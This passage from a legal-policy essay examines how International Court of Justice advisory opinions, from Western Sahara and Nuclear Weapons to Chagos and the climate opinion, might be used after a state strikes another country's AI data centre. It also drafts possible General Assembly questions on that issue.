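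These sums depend on records that AI companies usually keep secret, such as how many chips were running and what they were doing. If the owner would not release the records, the judges might award a lower global sum, or nothing for that part of the loss. The total would also be smaller if the case were brought under an old American commercial treaty, because the treaty would cover only trade between the two countries.

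## Advisory opinions: asking the Court without a great power's consent

No court could give most victims of a strike on an AI facility a binding judgment against the attacker. They could still try to have the International Court of Justice (ICJ) state the law in a non-binding advisory opinion. This does not require the attacker's consent, and no great power can veto a request by the General Assembly.

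### Who may ask, and what the answer binds

Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly or the Security Council ask the Court about "any legal question". The Assembly can authorise other UN bodies and agencies to ask too, but only about matters within their own work. A single government cannot ask, so a victim would have to persuade other states to vote for a request.

The Charter requires a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly for "important questions" and a simple majority for everything else, not counting abstentions. In December 1994 the Assembly voted by 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask the Court whether international law ever permits nuclear weapons, according to the UN General Assembly's *Request for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice* (1994). The request passed with 64 per cent of the votes cast, less than two thirds, so a simple majority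 was enough. No great power supported it: France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and China did not vote.

Article 12 of the Charter bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is handling it, so an attacker might argue that the Assembly cannot request an opinion on a strike the Council is already dealing with. The Court rejected a similar argument in 2004, holding that a request for an opinion is not a recommendation.

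The Court invites states to send written statements and speak at a hearing, but nobody is a defendant. In the climate case, 96 states and 11 international organisations spoke in December 2024. The UN also sends the judges a file of relevant documents. For a request about the occupied Palestinian territory, it sent *Materials Compiled Pursuant to Article 65, Paragraph 2 of the Statute* (2023).

An opinion does not bind any state, or even the body that asked for it. But the rules it describes may already bind states as treaty or customary law. A government that ignores an opinion therefore does not breach Article 94 of the Charter, but it may still breach the rule the judges explained.

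### The objection that a request gets around consent

A state that has refused to be sued can fairly object if its opponent uses the Assembly to bring the same dispute before the same judges. The ICJ's predecessor accepted that objection in 1923. Finland said that Soviet Russia had bound itself to give autonomy to Eastern Carelia, a region on the Russian side of their border, and the League of Nations' Council asked the court for an opinion. Russia was not a League member and refused to take part. The judges voted seven to four not to answer, because answering would have amounted to deciding the dispute. They also doubted that they could establish the facts without Russia.

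The ICJ has never followed that example. It said in 1950 that it gives its opinion to the UN body that asked, not to states, and so in principle should not refuse. Under Article 65 of its Statute it "may" give an opinion, so it is free to decline, but it requires "compelling reasons" to do so and has not found any.

The leading case concerned Western Sahara, then a Spanish colony. Morocco claimed the territory and in 1974 proposed to Spain that they take the matter to the ICJ. Spain did not agree, and the Assembly then asked the Court whether the territory had belonged to anyone when Spain colonised it in the 1880s, and what legal ties it had with Morocco and Mauritania.

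In 1975 the judges held that they did not need Spain's consent, because Spain had accepted the Charter and the Statute by joining the UN. They added that a lack of consent could still be a reason to decline if an opinion would get around a state's right to keep its disputes out of court. They answered because the Assembly needed advice on how to decolonise the territory and a question about the 1880s did not affect Spain's existing rights.

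Under this test, much depends on how the Assembly describes its purpose. Nearly any serious dispute concerns some part of the UN's work, so a well-drafted request can usually pass. The Court's opinion on Western Sahara did not help the people there much. The judges found no tie of sovereignty that could prevent self-determination, but within weeks Morocco sent about 350,000 civilians across the border, and Spain agreed to leave.

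### Nuclear Weapons: one refusal and one unclear answer

In 1992, three peace and disarmament groups launched a campaign for a ruling on nuclear weapons, according to WISE's *World Court Project*. They first succeeded at the World Health Organization (WHO). The Assembly for Peace Handbook's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Legality of the Threat* (2024) records that the WHO asked the Court in 1993 whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its legal obligations. The UN General Assembly made a broader request the following year.

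On 8 July 1996 the Court refused the WHO's request by eleven votes to three. The WHO could study and treat the health effects of nuclear weapons whether or not their use was lawful, so the question of lawfulness was outside its work. The International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency that may request opinions, would face the same difficulty if it asked whether a state could lawfully bomb a data centre. It would have to ask about its own work instead, such as protecting international communications.

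The International Court of Justice answered the Assembly the same day, in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). Some states had objected that the question was abstract and concerned no particular dispute. The judges replied that an opinion does not need a dispute, because its purpose is to advise the UN.

The judges agreed unanimously that any threat or use of nuclear weapons must satisfy both the Charter's rules on force and the laws of war. By eleven votes to three, they found no complete ban on the weapons. They split seven to seven on a paragraph saying that using the weapons would "generally" break the laws of war, but that the Court could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, with its "very survival" at stake. President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote carried the paragraph.

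The seven who opposed it disagreed with each other. Three had also voted against the finding that there was no complete ban, while Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, thought the use of nuclear weapons could be lawful in extraordinary circumstances. He wrote that the Court should have declined to answer if it had nothing to say on the main issue. Vladlen Vereshchetin of Russia replied, in effect, that judges who are asked to state the law cannot fill a gap in it. Oda, the only judge to vote against answering at all, blamed the question itself in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Oda*, because it asked whether the weapons were permitted "in any circumstance".

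A state that bombed a rival's AI facility would probably quote the passage on survival, and could argue that a sufficiently powerful AI system threatened its existence as much as an invasion would. But the judges were discussing a state that was already acting in self-defence, and they had agreed that force must meet the requirements of Article 51 of the Charter, which refers to an armed attack. They did not say that a state could use force without an armed attack because it feared for its survival.

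The opinion is less helpful to such a state on threats. The judges held that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. They added that whether a signalled intention to use force if certain events occur counts as a threat depends on several factors. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes a form of deterrence that relies on rivals expecting sabotage. A government that publicly promised to bomb any data centre that brought a rival close to AI dominance could therefore break the Charter before it attacked anything.

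All five great powers kept their nuclear weapons. The judges had also held unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the talks to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands based its unsuccessful 2014 cases on that duty.

### Chagos: an opinion against a permanent member

Britain separated the Chagos Archipelago from its colony Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. It then removed the islanders so that the United States could build a military base on Diego Garcia, the largest island. Mauritius could not sue Britain at the ICJ because Britain's optional-clause declaration excluded disputes with Commonwealth members. When Mauritius considered leaving the Commonwealth in 2004, Britain extended the exclusion to former members.

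Mauritius went to the Assembly instead. Its supporters said in the debate that Mauritius had delayed the request to allow time for talks with Britain, the United Nations reported. On 22 June 2017 the Assembly adopted the request by 94 votes to 15, with 65 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Request for an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2017). Britain and the United States voted against it, and the other three great powers abstained.

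The General Assembly asked the Court two questions. The International Court of Justice's *The General Assembly of the United Nations requests an advisory opinion* (2017) quotes the first, which was whether the decolonisation of Mauritius had been "lawfully completed". The second was what followed from Britain's continued administration of the islands. Neither question asked who owned them, but Britain took part and argued that this was in substance a dispute over sovereignty. Britain had a point, since even the United Nations University, in the Assembly for Peace Handbook's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Legal Consequences of the Separation* (2024), describes the request as helping to clarify the territorial dispute between the two countries.

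On 25 February 2019 the judges decided by twelve votes to two to answer the General Assembly's request. They held by thirteen votes to one that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius and had to end its administration of the Chagos Islands as rapidly as possible. Joan Donoghue, the American judge, voted against both decisions because she thought the opinion circumvented Britain's refusal to be sued. The majority replied that the Assembly wanted help with decolonisation, which it had worked on for decades. But it is hard to see how Britain could have complied with the opinion without conceding its dispute with Mauritius.

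That May the Assembly demanded, by 116 votes to 6, that Britain leave within six months. Britain refused.

### How a later tribunal used the Chagos opinion

Mauritius had meanwhile started a case against the Maldives over the sea boundary between the Maldives and the Chagos Islands. The Maldives relied on the *Monetary Gold* rule, arguing that nobody could draw the boundary without first deciding whether Mauritius or Britain owned the islands, and Britain was not a party to the case.

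In January 2021 a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this objection. It held that an advisory opinion does not bind states, but that its legal findings carry no less weight than those in a judgment. The chamber considered Britain's continuing claim to the islands a "mere assertion" and treated Mauritius as the coastal state. It drew the boundary in 2023.

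A victim of a strike could try the same approach. If the ICJ had already advised that an American attack on a data centre in China was unlawful, for example, the *Monetary Gold* rule might no longer stop China from suing Japan for letting the aircraft fly from bases in Japan. But the ICJ does not have to follow the chamber, and a great power would object that the two procedures had together decided its rights without its consent to either.

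### The 2025 agreement, signed but not in force

Britain opened talks with Mauritius in 2022 and announced a deal in October 2024. David Lammy, then foreign secretary, told Parliament that a binding judgment against Britain had seemed inevitable and would have put the base at risk. His statement is fairly good evidence that the opinion and the later tribunal ruling influenced Britain, although a minister defending an unpopular deal also had reason to stress the legal danger.

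Britain and Mauritius signed the treaty on 22 May 2025. It recognises Mauritian sovereignty over the whole Chagos archipelago and keeps the base on Diego Garcia for 99 years. Lynch reports in *Andy Burnham wants progress on Chagos Islands stalemate* that Britain would pay £165 million in each of the first three years and £120 million in the fourth. President Donald Trump called the treaty a "terrible deal". In April 2026 the British government paused the legislation needed to carry it out, saying it could not go ahead without American support.

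An analysis from the Institute for Security Studies, published as allAfrica's *Mauritius*, links the change in Washington to disputes over Greenland and to Britain's refusal to let the United States launch offensive operations against Iran from the island. On 27 October Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, acknowledged that the United States would not approve the current arrangements, according to allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* (2026).

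The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026) found no record of British ratification. It reports that the two prime ministers, Andy Burnham and Navin Ramgoolam, agreed on 4 November only to work on a shared plan by the end of the year. Asianet Newsable's *Mauritius Sets December Deadline for Chagos Archipelago Agreement Deal* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Mauritian foreign minister, Dhananjay Ramful, said his country would otherwise decide on another course of action.

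Santos (2026) points out in *Chagos Islands Deal Review* that the treaty still has some legal effect. A state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose unless it makes clear that it will not ratify. Britain rejected the opinion in 2019 and later signed a treaty that largely accepted it, but Mauritius is still waiting for the islands because a second great power objected.

### What followed the other opinions

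The table gives the Assembly's vote on each request and the completed months from that vote to the opinion.

| Opinion | Request: for–against–abstaining | Months | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Weapons, 1996 | 78–43–38 | 18 | The great powers kept their nuclear weapons |
| Israel's wall in the West Bank, 2004 | 90–8–74 | 7 | Israel kept building; the Assembly set up a register of damage |
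| Chagos, 2019 | 94–15–65 | 20 | Britain signed a treaty in 2025, not yet in force |
| Occupied Palestinian territory, 2024 | 87–26–53 | 18 | The Assembly gave Israel a year to leave; Israel stayed |
| Climate, 2025 | Adopted without a vote | 27 | The Assembly called on states to comply |
| UN presence in the occupied territory, 2025 | 137–12–22 | 10 | The Assembly endorsed the opinion; Israel demolished buildings at a UN compound in East Jerusalem |

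The last request was for an answer "with the utmost urgency" (United Nations, 2024). The Court took ten months, which is quick by its standards but was a long time for people who needed food. The judges found that Israel had to facilitate relief from the UN, including from UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and could not use starvation as a method of warfare, according to the United Nations' *President of International Court of Justice Cites Judicial Organ’s Legal Duties*.

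States may also agree to ask the Court a question and then disagree about the answer. No state called for a vote on the climate request in March 2023, but the resolution following up the opinion passed on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The American representative objected to "so-called obligations" drawn from non-binding conclusions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*. The resolution asked for a report on ways to advance compliance, but Climate Rights International complained in *UN* (2026) that the follow-up could not assess whether any state was complying.

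Lawyers interviewed in *Climate crisis* (Kouchakji, 2025) expected the Court's climate opinion to matter mostly in lawsuits in national courts. An opinion on strikes would probably have less effect there, because immunity usually prevents one country's courts from judging another government's military acts.

### From preventing climate harm to preventing cyber harm

In the climate opinion, the judges also held unanimously that states must use all means reasonably available to them to prevent significant harm to the environment, including harm by private companies. Lawyers call this duty due diligence. If it applied as strictly to computer networks, a state could be responsible for failing to stop criminals from wrecking a foreign data centre, even if nobody could prove that the state had hired them.

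Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, considers this possibility in the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026). He stresses that the Court did not extend its reasoning to cyber operations. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, recognises a much narrower duty. It applies only when a state knows about the harmful activity and the harm is serious, and it does not require the state to monitor its networks or prevent attacks in advance.

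Jensen expects some governments to apply the climate reasoning to cyber operations anyway, and he thinks this would go too far. The judges required states to act on "plausible indications of potential risks", and to notify and consult other states about planned activities that could cause significant harm. He thinks a duty to notify and consult about cyber operations would probably have prohibited Stuxnet, the malicious code that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. A duty to monitor private networks could also lead to much more government surveillance.

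As of July 2026, the extension was a prediction by someone who opposed it. It could help either side in a dispute over a strike. The victim could argue that the attacker's government had failed to control hackers, and the attacker could argue that the victim had ignored plausible signs that its AI system would harm other countries. But a breach of that duty would not by itself give the attacker a right to use force.

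### Two questions the Assembly could ask about AI facilities

As of late November 2026, no government or UN body appears to have proposed asking the ICJ about AI. But the UN General Assembly affirmed in its resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) that international law, including the UN Charter and the laws of war, applies throughout the life cycle of AI capabilities. A request for an advisory opinion could build on that resolution.

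A general question might read:

> What obligations do states have under international law when they threaten or use force, including destructive cyber operations, against facilities that train or run AI systems?

The consent objection would be weak because the question names no state or incident. The judges would have few disputed facts to settle. They could usefully say when using malicious code to destroy servers counts as force, and when a public warning to a rival counts as an unlawful threat.

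A broad question risks a vague answer, because the judges could restate the ordinary rules and avoid the most important issue, whether a state may strike before it has been attacked. Lawyers disagreed about this after the strikes on Iran in June 2025. Mary Ellen O'Connell of Notre Dame told the International Bar Association that pre-emptive strikes are always unlawful without Security Council approval, while Federica D'Alessandra, who co-chairs the association's Rule of Law Forum, said the law allows self-defence against an imminent attack under strict conditions.

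The Assembly could avoid that disagreement with a narrower question:

> May a state use force in self-defence against such a facility because of what an AI system may later be able to do, if no armed attack has occurred or is imminent?

This question still accuses no state, and it addresses the main argument for a preventive strike. The Court's existing case law points towards "no". A state that carried out a strike would then have to argue that it really had faced an imminent attack, which depends much more on evidence.

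After a real strike, the victim would probably prefer a question about that incident:

> Did State A violate international law when it destroyed a data centre in State B on 1 March, and what reparation does it owe?

State B would ask almost exactly this in a lawsuit, so State A's objection would be at its strongest. Western Sahara and Chagos both involved decolonisation, which the Assembly had long worked on, while a request made weeks after a single strike would have no such history. The judges might still answer, given their record, but they would have better grounds to refuse than in any of the cases in the table.

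The judges would also have trouble establishing the facts, since they would have to determine, possibly without State A's help, who carried out the attack and whether the building was doing military work. In the wall case, Thomas Buergenthal, the American judge, agreed that the Court had jurisdiction but voted against answering and against the findings on the merits, because he thought the Court lacked the facts to support them. An argument published in JUSTICE, a Jewish lawyers' journal, later relied on his dissent and on the test from the Western Sahara opinion, which asks whether the Court has enough information and evidence. The Assembly could reduce this problem by first sending investigators and including their report in the file. The problem would also be smaller if State A had admitted the strike and explained its reasons.

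The Assembly could also copy the Chagos approach:

> What are the legal consequences for UN members of the destruction of the data centre in State B on 1 March, in view of the Assembly's resolutions on AI and international security?

This wording connects the request to the Assembly's own work and asks what other states must do, such as refusing to help with further attacks. The judges would find such a request easier to accept. But they could not say much about the consequences of the attack without first deciding whether it was unlawful, so State A could fairly complain that the question was still largely the same.

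A finding against State A would be more useful to the victim than a general statement of law, especially in a later case against a state that had helped State A, but it would be harder to obtain. Governments that would support a question about every state's obligations might abstain on one that accused the United States or China. In the vote on the Chagos request, 65 states abstained.
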